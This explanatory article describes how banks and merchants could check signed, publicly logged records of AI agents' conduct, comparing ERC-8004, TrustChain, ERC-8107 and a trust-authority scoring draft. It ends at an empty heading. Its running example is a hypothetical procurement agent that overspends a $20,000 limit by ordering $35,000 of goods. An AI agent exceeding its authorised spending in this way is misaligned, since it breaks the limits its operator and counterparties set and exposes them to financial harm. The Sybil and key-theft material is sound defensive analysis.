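# Signed public trust records for AI agents

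## What a signed trust record is and how a bank would use one

A signed trust record is a collection of digitally signed statements about the conduct of one AI agent. Parties outside the firm running the agent can look up and check these statements. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks with little supervision, such as ordering goods or paying invoices. Its operator is the person or organisation that deploys it and is responsible for it. A counterparty is an outside party, such as a bank or a merchant, that must decide whether to deal with the agent.

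Agents already do business with strangers on a large scale. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026) cites one marketplace that reported 69,000 autonomous bots and 165 million transactions, with no shared way for participants to judge one another. The transactions totaled about $50 million, or some 30 cents each. Few people would bother to look into anyone's past for so little money, but they would have more reason to do so for a bank payment.

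Suppose a supplier's procurement agent, a program that buys materials on the supplier's behalf, instructs a bank to pay $40,000 for machine parts. Last week the agent ordered $35,000 of goods from a wholesaler, where its spending limit was $20,000. This was a violation, meaning an act by an agent that breaks a stated rule, such as a spending limit, a contract term or a law. The wholesaler knows about the violation, and the supplier probably does too, but the bank doesn't.

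### What the bank can find out today

The bank can check that the instruction arrived with valid credentials, but these reveal little about the agent. *Trust Scoring and Identity Verification for Autonomous AI Agent Payment Transactions* (Sharif, 2026) notes that agents typically identify themselves with static API keys, which work like passwords for software and do not distinguish between several agents under one account. A key also usually belongs to a single service, so nothing connects the credential the agent used at the wholesaler with the one it presents to the bank. The agent may describe itself, for instance with an Agent Card, the format in which agents on the Agent2Agent protocol advertise their skills and origin. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) classes these cards as self-claims and raises the question of who vouches for their accuracy.

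The supplier's own controls may have caught the overspending, but such controls rarely help outsiders. For *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) reviewed the public repositories of several open-source tools for governing agents in October 2026. If a tool checked an agent's model and software tools, it did so only within the organisation running the agent, and they found no way for another organisation to see the check. The bank therefore has to ask the supplier, which has reasons not to tell it.

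Payment firms are working on part of the problem under the name "know your agent", after the "know your customer" rules that require banks to identify their clients. *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026) covers a conference where two industry leaders warned that banks' fraud and identity controls were not made for software acting as the customer. By September, Visa and Mastercard had released products for managing agent risk and were working with Ant International on a shared protocol, according to *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026). *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) reports that pilots from Visa, BILL, Billtrust and Kinexys by J.P. Morgan followed in November. PYMNTS's *Why It's Time to Know Your Agent* (2026) describes a gap in establishing who an agent is and whether it has authority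 to transact. A bank that could answer both questions well would know that the agent belongs to the supplier and may spend the supplier's money, but it would still know nothing about the wholesaler.

### What a signature proves

A trust record would give the bank a statement signed by the wholesaler, for example that agent 7f3a ordered $35,000 of goods on 26 November against a limit of $20,000.

To sign the statement, the wholesaler uses two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it shares freely. Its software first computes a hash of the statement, which is a short fingerprint (32 bytes under the common function SHA-256) that changes completely if a single character of the statement changes. The software then combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches both the statement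 and the key. As long as the signature scheme is secure and the private key stays secret, nobody else can produce a signature that passes this check.

A signed statement therefore shows which key signed a claim and that nobody has altered the claim since, but it does not show that the agent overspent. If the wholesaler misread its own contract and signed a false accusation, the signature would still be valid.

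### The query, step by step

Before it looks anything up, the bank needs to know that it is dealing with the agent the record describes. Sharif proposes a way to check this in an Internet-Draft, a working document with no official standing yet, submitted to the body that writes internet standards. The verifier sends the agent 32 random bytes. The agent signs the hash of those bytes with its private key and returns the signature, which the verifier checks against the agent's registered public key. Each challenge works once and expires within 60 seconds, so an eavesdropper cannot record a valid answer and replay it. In Sharif's design a central service does the checking, though a bank that has the public key could do it itself. Nguyen and Husain make the agent's identifier the hash of its public key, so the bank can derive the identifier itself and an agent cannot pick someone else's. The agent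 signs the payment instruction with the same private key, so the bank knows that the key's holder sent it.

To fetch the record, the bank next sends the identifier to the record keeper, which stores the trust record and answers queries about it. The keeper could be a company, a federation of organisations or a blockchain. Sharif specifies an ordinary web request that needs no login and compares it to looking up a website's address. In this example, the keeper returns three statements about agent 7f3a, including the wholesaler's.

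The bank then checks the signature on each statement, which requires each author's public key and some assurance that, for example, the wholesaler's key belongs to the wholesaler. Websites solve the same problem with certificates, in which a certificate authority vouches that a key belongs to a particular name. The bank discards any statement whose signature fails the check or whose author it cannot identify.

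Each signature protects only its own statement, so a record keeper could delete the wholesaler's complaint and the other two statements would still pass the signature check. One defence is a hash chain, in which every new entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If the keeper changes or removes an old entry, the hashes of all later entries stop matching. Sharif requires such a chain for each agent's transactions. But chains are slow to check, because the bank has to recompute every link from the entry it cares about to the latest one.

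A Merkle tree does the job with far fewer steps. The keeper hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until a single hash remains at the top. With eight entries the tree looks like this:

```
                      root
                 /            \
            h1234              h5678
           /     \            /     \
        h12       h34      h56       h78
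        / \       / \      / \       / \
      h1   h2   h3   h4  h5   h6   h7   h8
```

Say the wholesaler's statement is entry 3. The bank computes h3 from the statement itself, and the keeper supplies h4, h12 and h5678. Combining h3 with h4 gives h34, combining h12 with h34 gives h1234, and combining h1234 with h5678 gives the root. If this matches the root that the keeper has signed and published, entry 3 is in the log exactly as the bank received it. Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. A log of eight entries needs three supplied hashes, and a log of 1,048,576 entries (2^20) needs 20, or 640 bytes. Checking an entry in a hash chain of that length could take a million steps.

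A transparency log is a public, append-only list that lets outsiders detect altered or removed entries in this way. Engineers developed the best-known kind for web certificates, to expose certificate authorities that vouch for the wrong party. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling explain in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* that a log cannot stop anyone from issuing a bad certificate, but it lets the affected parties notice. They add that the mechanism suits any kind of data. Agent developers have begun to borrow the idea. The prototype in *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2026) includes a log service that records agents' registrations, trust-related information and changes over their lifetime.

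A proof of this kind shows that an entry is present, but not that the keeper handed over everything the log holds about agent 7f3a. A keeper who wanted to protect the supplier could leave the complaint out of its answer. The bank could download the whole log and search it, or pay someone else to. A neater option is a verifiable map, which transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains. In a map, the identifier determines one position in the tree. If that position holds the agent's full list of statements, a keeper that drops one from its answer produces a root that does not match. The software that transparency.dev documents supports maps only experimentally.

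The bank must also check that the answer is recent. The earlier checks would all pass on an honest copy of the log from two weeks ago, before the agent overspent. So the bank rejects a signed root whose time stamp is older than, say, an hour. It also checks the new root against the one it saved on its last visit. If the log had four entries then, the saved root was h1234. The keeper can prove that it has only added entries since by supplying one hash, h5678, which must produce the new root when combined with h1234. As transparency.dev stresses, this protection depends on clients keeping old roots. If nobody has kept one, the keeper can alter an entry and recompute the tree without leaving a trace.

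Finally, the bank applies its own policy. If an agent broke a spending limit in the past 30 days, the bank might hold any payment above $10,000 from that agent until a person at the supplier confirms it, or it might pay anyway. The bank also needs a rule for when the record keeper is offline. Sharif recommends rejecting agents that the bank has never verified and using saved results for the rest.

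### What the bank no longer needs, and what it still has to trust

The bank can run this query without an account on the supplier's systems, a software link to them, or the supplier's cooperation at the time of the query. Not needing cooperation matters most, because a supplier embarrassed by recent events cannot delay or edit the answer. The bank still has to build a connection to the record keeper and maintain a list of authors whose keys it accepts. The agent also has to answer the challenge, although the bank can treat silence as grounds for refusal.

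The bank must still trust the author of each entry, here the wholesaler, to have told the truth and understood the contract. It must also trust the record keeper, though the mathematics reduces how much. A dishonest keeper can show the bank one version of the log and the wholesaler another, each internally consistent. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and conclude that users must treat each log as a trusted third party. The bank and the wholesaler would detect the discrepancy if they compared roots, so honest keepers have a reason to publish theirs widely.

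The challenge proves that whoever answered holds the private key, but not that the agent answered, because the key may have been stolen. Sharif concedes that if an operator leaves the key unprotected on a disk and an attacker copies it, the protocol cannot prevent the impersonation and can only check for odd behaviour afterwards. An operator could also give the agent a new key and leave the complaint attached to the old one.

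### From agent IDs to records written by counterparties

The proposal to attach such a history to an AI system comes from Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*. Their model was the aircraft. A plane's tail number leads to its incident and maintenance history, which regulators and airlines can consult before they rely on it. An agent ID would likewise combine an identifier with linked information, such as certifications, a description of the system and prior incidents. They thought incident histories would matter most for future agents that act on their own over long periods, and they named large financial transactions as one of the settings where a service might reasonably demand an ID. (Whether an incident should attach to one running copy of an agent, to its user or to every copy of the system is a difficult question in its own right.)

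Chan and colleagues also set out four conditions that must hold before anyone can trust an ID. Applied to the bank, they look like this:

| Condition | What can go wrong | The bank's check |
|---|---|---|
| The ID that arrives is the one its author created | Someone alters it on the way | The signature on each statement |
| The claimed author is the real author | An attacker writes a statement and passes it off as the wholesaler's | The author's public key and certificate |
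| The ID belongs to the agent at hand | An attacker's agent presents another agent's clean ID | The random challenge |
| The bank trusts the author | The author is careless or dishonest | The bank's own judgement |

The proposal focuses on the technical conditions and sets aside trust in the author. It also distinguishes verifiability from accuracy, since an author can meet all four conditions and still make a mistake. For example, as of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described the model. A verifiable link to that document would have led readers to outdated information.

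In the basic version of the scheme, the company running the AI system for its users would create the ID and link it to an incident database. But that company often cannot see the harm. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that passes malicious instructions to another firm's agent, with effects that appear only at the second firm. The paper therefore argues that counterparties, including other agents, should be able to file incident reports. An ID that stays the same across services would also help investigators detect incidents that span several platforms. If the procurement agent overspends at the wholesaler, then at a shipping company, then at a software vendor, each company sees only one incident. A shared ID would show that all three complaints concern the same agent, which service-specific login tokens cannot do. In 2025, *Infrastructure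 for AI Agents* listed a registry or reviewing system for agents as an open research question. By August 2026, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) had recommended a mechanism that tracks agents' past conduct and makes it available to counterparties, but warned that it fails if agents can return under new identities.

### Reputation, trust and the difference a score makes

Two parties can read the same record and reasonably do different things. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) defines reputation as an agent's public, verifiable history, and trust as a private threshold that each party sets and that varies with the situation. The paper is about choosing an agent for a task, but the distinction also applies to payments. The procurement agent has one reputation, which includes the complaint. The bank, with $40,000 at stake and little hope of recovering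 a mistaken transfer, may decide that the agent falls short of its threshold. A stationery shop that ships only after the money arrives has no reason to care about the complaint.

The bank can apply its own threshold only if the record contains enough detail, and proposals differ on what a query should return. A list of violations shows which rule the agent broke, when, and who reported it. The bank can then ignore a late delivery and act on an overspend, or discount a complaint from a firm it distrusts. A trust score reduces the record to a single number. In Sharif's draft, a public query returns a score with a recommendation, spending limits and a few totals, including the number of transactions and the success rate. A bank that reads "1,000 transactions, 99.9% successful" cannot tell whether the one failure was a returned parcel last year or a $15,000 overspend last week.

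Scores still appeal to a business that handles thousands of agents and cannot read every file. Consumer credit suggests that scores and evidence can coexist. *AGTP-TRUST* (2026), another Internet-Draft, takes consumer credit as its model because it keeps identifiers, evidence and scores in separate layers. Several bureaus can score the same person differently, and lenders choose which bureau to believe for each decision. A bank can start from the score and check the entries behind it when the sum is large enough, provided the evidence stays open to inspection. Otherwise, the bank has to trust the scorer's judgement as well as its honesty.

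Current proposals differ on who should keep the record and on whether a bank should check an agent's past at all. Supporters of an open ledger want anyone to be able to write and read feedback about agents without a central gatekeeper. One example is ERC-8004, a proposed standard whose registries have been live on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026, according to *AgentValve* (2026). Supporters of a trust authority, including Sharif, want a dedicated service to gather the evidence, score each agent and answer queries. Nguyen and Husain would have the bank check the agent's present state through configuration attestation, which is evidence that the agent is running an approved model, approved tools and an approved system prompt (its operator's standing instructions).

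## The case for an open ledger that anyone can write to

If one company keeps the record of agents' conduct, it can delete complaints, and the whole record could be lost if the company closes. Supporters of an open ledger want to avoid this dependence on one company. Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026) compares such a company to the operator of a review site, who can invent praise, suppress criticism or remove a rating that embarrasses a valuable client. Singh (2026), in *What is ERC-8004?*, argues that today's trust systems all depend on a company in the middle, such as the marketplace that stores reviews or the card network that handles disputed payments. Agents from different firms and countries often have no such company in common, so Singh favours keeping their records "somewhere no single party controls". Both pieces come from firms that sell access to blockchains and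 would profit if the idea were adopted.

A blockchain is a database that many independent computers copy and update under shared rules. This removes a weakness of ordinary transparency logs, whose keeper could show the bank one version and the wholesaler another. Everyone who runs an Ethereum computer holds the same entries, so the bank can search its own copy and nobody can leave the complaint out. If the bank doesn't want to run its own computer, it has to ask a commercial service for the entries. That service could leave some out, although the bank could check its answer against a second service.

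Supporters also want readers to judge the entries for themselves. Singh reports that people discussing the ERC-8004 proposal argued early on that a single official score would invite monopoly and gaming. With an open ledger, rival firms can compete to interpret the same entries. CryptoSlate reported that Ethereum's official account described the aim at launch as letting AI services "interoperate without gatekeepers".

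### ERC-8004 and its three registries

De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) published the first version of *ERC-8004* on 13 August 2025. An ERC, or Ethereum Request for Comments, is a proposal for an interface that programs on Ethereum can share. De Rossi leads AI work at the wallet company MetaMask and Crapis leads it at the Ethereum Foundation, according to Devcon's *Panel*. Ellis works at Google, and Erik Reppel of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase later joined as a fourth author. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) record in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* that the system went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. By September it was running on more than twenty networks.

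ERC-8004 defines three registries. Each is a smart contract, meaning a program that all the blockchain's computers run and whose results they all store.

The Identity Registry gives each agent a numbered token of the kind used for digital collectibles. The token links to a file with the agent's name, a description and the web addresses where others can reach it. Whoever owns the token owns the agent's identity and can sell it.

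The Reputation Registry holds feedback about agents from the parties that dealt with them. The wholesaler's complaint would go here.

The Validation Registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. The agent's owner names a validator and points to a piece of work, and the validator responds with a number from 0 to 100. The validator might repeat the task after putting down a deposit, which it loses if it reports dishonestly. Or it might rely on secure hardware that proves which code ran, or on a mathematical proof that a particular model produced the output.

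### How the wholesaler would file its complaint

The wholesaler sends the Reputation Registry a transaction with the agent's number, a value, and up to two tags that explain what the value measures. The value can be negative and can have decimals. For an order $15,000 over the limit, the wholesaler could write:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | 8150 |
| Value | −15000 |
| Decimals | 0 |
| First tag | spendingLimit |
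| Second tag | USD |
| Link | The address of a file with the contract and the order |
| Hash | The fingerprint of that file |

The wholesaler would have to invent the tags. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* lists example tags such as uptime, success rate, response time and trading yield, but none for a broken rule. If the next merchant writes "overLimit" instead, a search for "spendingLimit" will miss its complaint.

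The contract takes the author's address from the transaction, so nobody can file a complaint in the wholesaler's name without the wholesaler's key. It also looks up who owns or operates the agent in the Identity Registry and rejects feedback from those addresses, which stops the supplier from rating its own agent unless it uses another wallet. The bank still has to find out which address belongs to the wholesaler, because reviewers don't register anywhere. This can be hard when a regulated custodian holds a firm's signing keys, a case that a developer described in the *ERC-8004* discussion thread on the Ethereum Magicians forum. The firm's feedback then appears under the custodian's address, and the firm loses its history if it changes custodian.

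The registry stores only the value, its decimals, the two tags and whether the author has revoked the entry. The link and the hash go into the blockchain's event log, which outside software can read but other smart contracts cannot. The contract and the order stay in the linked file, wherever the wholesaler hosts it. If the wholesaler closes its website, the bank will still find "−15000, spendingLimit, USD" but no evidence for it, and the hash can't restore the lost file. Quicknode therefore recommends IPFS, a file-sharing network that finds files by their content, though somebody must keep a copy there too. So the accusation survives the closure of any firm, as promised, but the evidence may not.

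If the complaint was a mistake, only the wholesaler can revoke it. Revoking marks the entry without deleting it, so the bank can see that the wholesaler complained and then withdrew the complaint. Anyone may attach a response to an entry, again as a link and a hash. The supplier could post proof that it paid a penalty, and a data firm could label the complaint as spam, but the registry doesn't decide who is right.

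The claim that nobody controls the ledger also needs a qualification. Chain.Love's *ERC-8004* is a guide to a copy of the contracts on the Filecoin network. It describes those contracts as upgradeable and lists an owner's address for each network. The owner of an upgradeable contract can usually replace its code. If the Ethereum contracts work the same way, their owner could change which entries the registry accepts or returns, although the old event log would remain on the blockchain.

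### How the bank would read it

The bank can fetch individual entries or ask for a summary, but for a summary it must name the reviewers to count. Docs.rs' *erc8004 0.4.0*, which documents a software library for the standard, warns that the list of reviewers must not be empty because unfiltered feedback invites spam and Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many.

Suppose that agent 8150 has three kinds of feedback:

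- the wholesaler's −15,000 under "spendingLimit"
- a 95 for quality from a shipping company
- two hundred 100s for quality from addresses the bank has never heard of

If the bank lists the wholesaler and the shipping company and asks about "spendingLimit", it gets one entry with a value of −15,000. The two hundred unknown reviewers have no effect. But if the bank lists only the shipping company, it gets no entries under that tag, and the agent appears to have no problems. The filter that excludes fake praise also excludes a true complaint from a firm the bank doesn't know. The bank also has to choose its tag carefully, because an average of the wholesaler's and the shipping company's values would be −7,452.5, which is neither a sum of money nor a quality score.

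Once it has found the complaint, the bank can follow the link, check the file against the hash and read the contract. The file may include proof of payment, which shows that the wholesaler and the agent did business but not that the agent had a $20,000 limit.

A bank that relies on someone else's score could miss the complaint. Quicknode's explorer, a website for browsing the registry, computes its feedback score only from values between 0 and 100 under approved tags, so the −15,000 would not change the agent's score. The wholesaler could instead write a 0 under a common tag such as "safety", but then the bank would have to open the file to learn what went wrong.

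Every network also has its own copy of the registries. If the wholesaler complains on Base, a network linked to Ethereum, a bank that searches only Ethereum won't find the complaint. An agent's registration file can list its identities on other networks, but the owner writes that list and could leave one out.

### Revisions and current status

A later version of ERC-8004 on Ethereum's standards site moved the ratings onto the blockchain. The live contracts then dropped the requirement that an agent authorise its reviewers.

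| | First version | Later text | Live contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can give feedback | Registered clients the agent has authorised | Any address the agent has authorised | Any address except the agent's owner and operators |
| Rating | Optional, in a file the client hosts | 0 to 100, on the blockchain | Any positive or negative number, on the blockchain |
| Reviewer list for summaries | No summary function | Optional | Required |

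The change in who can give feedback matters most for the bank. Under the earlier rules, an agent authorised a client to give feedback when it accepted the client's task. The procurement agent is a buyer, so the wholesaler was never its client and would have needed permission that the supplier had no reason to give. In the *ERC-8004* thread, one group of developers had urged dropping this requirement, arguing that it discouraged honest feedback without stopping Sybil attacks, since a cheat can authorise its own fake clients.

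The Validation Registry is not part of the official system on live networks. Singh reported in September 2026 that its developers had withdrawn it to rework it with specialists in secure hardware. In July an outside developer put a version on Base, and stated in the *ERC-8004* thread that it made no claim to be the official one. Even a finished registry might not help much with violations, because the published rules let only the agent's owner or operator request a check, and a supplier whose agent has just overspent is unlikely to request one.

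ERC-8004 was still a draft in September 2026. Anyone can deploy contracts that follow a draft, so the system could go live before the Ethereum community had adopted the standard. The standard's interface may change again. The two designs below are also proposals: ERC-8107, which has reached the review stage, and TrustChain, which is an Internet-Draft. An Internet-Draft expires after six months at most unless its author replaces it. The current version of TrustChain expires on 11 December 2026.

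### What the designers leave to others

ERC-8004 does not define a good score, identify honest reviewers or specify what a rating means. De Rossi and colleagues left scoring outside the blockchain so that specialised services, including scoring firms, auditors and insurers, could build on the raw data. The later text acknowledges that Sybil attacks remain possible and describes the protocol's contribution as making feedback public in a common format. It anticipates that others will build reputation systems for the reviewers.

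The forum thread illustrates why a standard might not fix a scoring formula. One participant compared an agent with 500 ratings from 3 addresses to an agent with 150 ratings from 120 addresses, and proposed dividing the number of distinct addresses by the number of ratings, which gives the first agent 0.006 and the second 0.8. Another participant replied that one person could control all 120 addresses. That participant suggested giving more weight to reviewers with a verifiable history of dealing with the agent, and preferred to let outside scorers compete over the method. If the standard had fixed the first formula, cheats could have worked out how many wallets they needed to get a high score.

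This division of labour makes sense only if someone does the remaining work. Xiong and colleagues concluded from the first months of use that the Reputation Registry, as deployed, cannot function as a trust signal.

The bank wants to know whether an agent breaks spending limits more often than others do, and repeated complaints would be evidence of that even if no two runs were alike. Some developers doubt that ratings can mean much. One of them, who wrote an earlier Ethereum standard, pointed out in the thread that the same agent given the same task twice will usually produce different results. That is a fair objection to treating a score of 90 as a guarantee about the next run, but the bank doesn't need to predict that run's exact result.

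ERC-8004 also attaches no penalty to a bad record. Several developers have proposed additions, including deposits that an agent loses if it fails a client. Sumeet Chougule, who worked on the reference software for ERC-8004, proposed a separate incident registry with a process for handling reports that involves a bond, a challenge and arbitration. Such a registry would suit the wholesaler's complaint better than a star rating. Another participant defended leaving enforcement out, arguing that rules about delegation and compliance can sit in separate layers above the basic record.

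### TrustChain: trust that flows from known parties

The bank in the example had to list its trusted reviewers by hand. TrustChain instead computes how far to trust an agent from its dealings with parties that are already trusted. *Trust Computation for the TrustChain Bilateral Ledger Protocol* (Iftode, 2026) adds this calculation to an earlier draft that specified the records but left the calculation out.

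In TrustChain, each participant keeps its own hash chain instead of sharing one blockchain, and both sides sign every interaction. When the procurement agent orders machine parts, it writes the order into a block, signs the block and adds it to its chain. The wholesaler checks the block, copies the order exactly into a new block, signs that and adds it to its own chain. Each block points to the other party. If the supplier later shows the bank a shortened chain without the order, the bank will find the missing order if it also checks the wholesaler's chain.

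Software then turns the blocks into a network. Each block adds 0.5 to the capacity of a link from its author to the other party. Certain well-known participants, called seeds, count as fully trusted. An agent's score depends on how much "flow" can reach it from the seeds, as if the links were pipes of different widths. Here is a small network with one seed:

```
seed --6--> wholesaler       --5--> procurement agent
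seed --4--> shipping company --3--> procurement agent

wholesaler --1--> attacker --100 each--> 1,000 fakes --100 each--> target
```

The standard method finds a path with spare capacity, sends as much along it as the link with the least capacity allows, subtracts that amount from each link and repeats until no such path is left. For the procurement agent, the path through the wholesaler carries 5 and the path through the shipping company carries 3, so the maximum flow is 8. The seed's links have a total capacity of 10, so the agent's flow score is 8/10 = 0.8.

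The attacker wants a high score for the target account. The attacker has made two real purchases from the wholesaler, whose two blocks give the link a capacity of 1. It has also created 1,000 fake accounts that trade frequently with one another and with the target. The links from the attacker to the fakes could carry 100,000 units, but every path from the seed to the target passes through the link of capacity 1, so the maximum flow is 1 and the target's flow score is 0.1. Adding another million fakes would not change the score. Without the two real purchases, no flow would reach the target and its score would be zero. Iftode calls this rule the Sybil gate.

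This protection is limited because the software computes the flow to each account separately, so every one of the 1,000 fakes also scores 0.1. An attacker can therefore create a thousand slightly trusted accounts, even though it can't easily create a highly trusted one this way. It can also increase the link's capacity by making more purchases, and a 30-cent purchase adds as much as a $30,000 one.

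The final trust score multiplies three factors:

trust = connectivity × integrity × diversity

Connectivity is the flow score divided by 3. Integrity is the share of the agent's chain that passes the hash and signature checks before the first error. Diversity is the number of distinct partners divided by 5, capped at 1. The procurement agent has two partners, so if its chain is intact, it gets 0.8/3 × 1 × 2/5 ≈ 0.11. The target's fake partners raise its diversity to 1, so it gets 0.1/3 × 1 × 1 ≈ 0.03. The procurement agent's flow score is eight times the target's, but its final score is only about three times as high.

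The division by 3 looks like an error. Iftode explains the number as the count of independent paths an agent needs for full credit, but the flow score is a fraction that never exceeds 1. Connectivity therefore never exceeds 1/3, and no agent other than a seed can score above 0.33. (The draft also allows an alternative to maximum flow based on random walks from the seeds, whose result is likewise at most 1.)

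A bigger problem for the bank is that TrustChain counts interactions whether or not they went well. The $35,000 order that broke the spending limit adds as much capacity as an order that kept to it. The only misconduct that sets the score to zero is signing two conflicting versions of a block. If the wholesaler recorded its complaint as a new block addressed to the agent, the formula would add 0.5 to the capacity of the link between them and could raise the agent's score, although the bank could still read the complaint. TrustChain is better suited to choosing whose statements deserve attention. The bank could use it to decide whether the wholesaler is an established business, and then read what the wholesaler wrote.

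Somebody also has to choose the seeds. A bank that picks its own seeds keeps the freedom that supporters of open ledgers value, but if everyone uses the same list, whoever maintains it becomes a gatekeeper.

### ERC-8107: signed endorsements and denials

In *ERC-8107* (Bryan, 2025), participants state whom they trust instead of having it inferred from their dealings. The proposal is modeled on the web of trust in OpenPGP, an encryption standard whose users vouch for one another's keys. Participants go by names from the Ethereum Name Service, which gives blockchain addresses readable labels. One participant can sign an endorsement of another, marked Marginal or Full, and can later withdraw it. A participant can also issue a denial, which means it refuses to rely on another participant even if others endorse that participant.

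Suppose the bank fully endorses a trade association, and the association gives the procurement agent a Marginal endorsement. If the bank requires at least Marginal trust at every step, this path passes. If it requires Full trust, the path fails at the second step. Ten more Marginal endorsements would not help, because the registry checks one path at a time and doesn't add endorsements together. Bryan differs from OpenPGP in this respect. A crowd of fake endorsers therefore gains nothing unless someone on a path from the bank vouches for one of them. But a single careless endorser on such a path is enough to let a bad agent through.

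The wholesaler could respond to the overspend with a denial, but this would affect only the wholesaler's own decisions and any path that relied on its endorsement. The path through the trade association would still pass, so the supplier would present that one. If the bank also denied the agent, no path from the bank to the agent would pass, but the bank would first have to learn of the overspend. The wholesaler's denial gives no reason, so the bank would still need the wholesaler's complaint, with the contract and the order attached.

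## The case for a trust authority that scores agents and answers queries

With an open ledger, the bank must identify reviewers, interpret their tags and spot fake praise, and every other bank that deals with the agent must repeat the work. A trust authority would do this work once and give every bank a score or a recommendation.

An authority could also notice misuse that no single bank or merchant can. Suppose a thief copies the procurement agent's key and orders $700 of goods from each of twenty merchants in one afternoon. Each merchant sees only a modest order from a known agent, but an authority that is told about every order would see that they total $14,000. Sharif requires the authority to add up each agent's spending over a rolling 24 hours, so if the agent's daily limit were $5,000, the authority would refuse the eighth order. The authority must also cap the combined spending of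 each developer's agents, and when a developer revokes an agent, the revocation must take effect within a second.

Mistakes are easier to fix when someone is responsible for the record. Under ERC-8004, only the wholesaler can revoke a mistaken complaint. An authority could ask both firms for the contract, conclude that the wholesaler had misread it and restore the agent's score. An authority also gives the bank an answer it can use immediately. Otherwise, someone at the bank might need an hour to read the contract and the order, which is too long for most automated payments.

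### How Sharif's authority computes a score

Sharif's draft, revised in August 2026, has one service, the trust authority, register agents, watch their payments and score them. Its architecture diagram labels this service AgentPass, the name of Sharif's own product. The operator registers the agent's public key with the authority. When the agent correctly answers the random challenge described earlier, the authority returns the agent's score and level, along with a recommendation.

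The score starts from five dimensions, each between 0 and 100:

| Dimension | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code attestation | Whether a cryptographic check has matched the agent's code to its declared specification | 60 |
| Execution success | Share of past transactions with no anomaly, dispute or reversal | 99 |
| Behavioural consistency | How closely amounts, recipients and timing follow the agent's usual pattern | 70 |
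| Operational tenure | How long the agent has been registered and active | 51 |
| Anomaly history | Fewer and milder anomalies give a higher value | 70 |

Each dimension counts for a fifth, so the raw score here is 350/5 = 70. Sharif doesn't explain how to turn ten months of activity into a number between 0 and 100, so two authorities could both follow the draft and reach different scores.

The authority then adds a bonus between −30 and +30. A successful transaction adds half a point. The authority subtracts 2 points for an attempt to exceed the agent's limit, 5 for an anomaly, and 20 for a critical anomaly, meaning three or more anomalies at once. It subtracts 15 for repeated payments just below the limit, because they suggest that someone is testing how much the agent can spend. A failed challenge subtracts 10, which seems harsh on the agent because the most likely culprit is an impostor.

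The final score determines how much the agent may spend:

| Level | Score | Limit per transaction | Limit per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0–19 | $0 | $0 |
| 1 | 20–39 | $10 | $50 |
| 2 | 40–59 | $100 | $500 |
| 3 | 60–79 | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| 4 | 80–100 | $50,000 | $200,000 |

Only a level 4 agent can make the $40,000 payment. Suppose the procurement agent has a raw score of 70 and a bonus of 15, and then has a critical anomaly. If the five dimensions stay fixed, its score changes as follows:

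| | Bonus | Score | Limit per transaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the anomaly | +15 | 85 | $50,000 |
| After the anomaly (−20) | −5 | 65 | $1,000 |
| After 30 clean transactions (+15) | +10 | 80 | $1,000 until it has spent 30 days at level 3, then $50,000 |

The wait prevents the agent from returning to level 4 the same day by making thirty tiny purchases in an afternoon. In practice, the anomaly would also lower the agent's points for anomaly history and probably for consistency, and every five points lost on a dimension take one point off the score.

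The draft is also unclear about the size of the penalty. If the agent loses 5 points for each of the three anomalies on top of the 20, its score falls by 35 points to 50, which is level 2, with a limit of $100. It would then need 60 clean transactions and at least 44 days to return to level 4.

*ATTP* (Sharif, 2026), a June draft that covers any action an agent might take, not only payments, applies stricter rules to the same event. One critical anomaly sends a level 4 agent straight to level 2. To return to level 4, the agent needs at least 30 days and 100 successful actions at level 2, then 90 days and 500 successful actions at level 3, plus a manual sign-off from its operator. The anomaly therefore keeps the agent below level 4 for at least 120 days under *ATTP*, compared with at least 30 under the other draft. Neither draft presents data showing which period is better.

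The overspend at the wholesaler might not trigger any of these penalties. The August draft treats a payment as unusually large if it exceeds five times the agent's average, so a $35,000 order qualifies only if the average is below $7,000. The order is also within the level 4 limit of $50,000. The $20,000 limit was the wholesaler's, and Sharif's authority has no record of it. The order could therefore count as a success and add half a point.

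If the wholesaler disputed the order, the agent's success rate would fall only slightly. For an agent with 1,000 transactions, one dispute lowers the rate by 0.1 percentage points and the score by 0.02. Sharif doesn't specify how a wholesaler would report a dispute. An authority could add a reporting channel and a penalty for confirmed violations. Without them, the score mostly measures how unusual an agent's payments are, which is more useful for catching a thief than for catching an agent that breaks contracts.

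### What the bank learns from a query

After the anomaly, the authority's reply to a query about agent 7f3a might contain this:

```
status            ACTIVE
score             65
level             3
recommendation    ALLOW_WITH_LIMITS
limits            $1,000 per transaction, $5,000 per day
history           1,000 transactions, 99% successful, 310 days
```

The reply lists no violations, and the bank can't tell that the score was 85 last week or why it fell. Sharif also forbids the authority from showing the five dimensions to anyone but the agent's owner. This is meant to keep cheats from finding out which dimension is easiest to raise, but it also keeps honest banks from seeing the dimensions.

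Sharif's specified reply fields don't include a signature. In a list of remaining risks, the draft recommends but doesn't require that authorities sign their replies. The sample reply in *ATTP* is also unsigned. An encrypted web connection would protect the reply on its way to the bank. But if the bank later had to justify the payment to an auditor, it could show only its own copy of the unsigned reply, and the authority could deny having sent it.

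### GoDaddy's Trust Index

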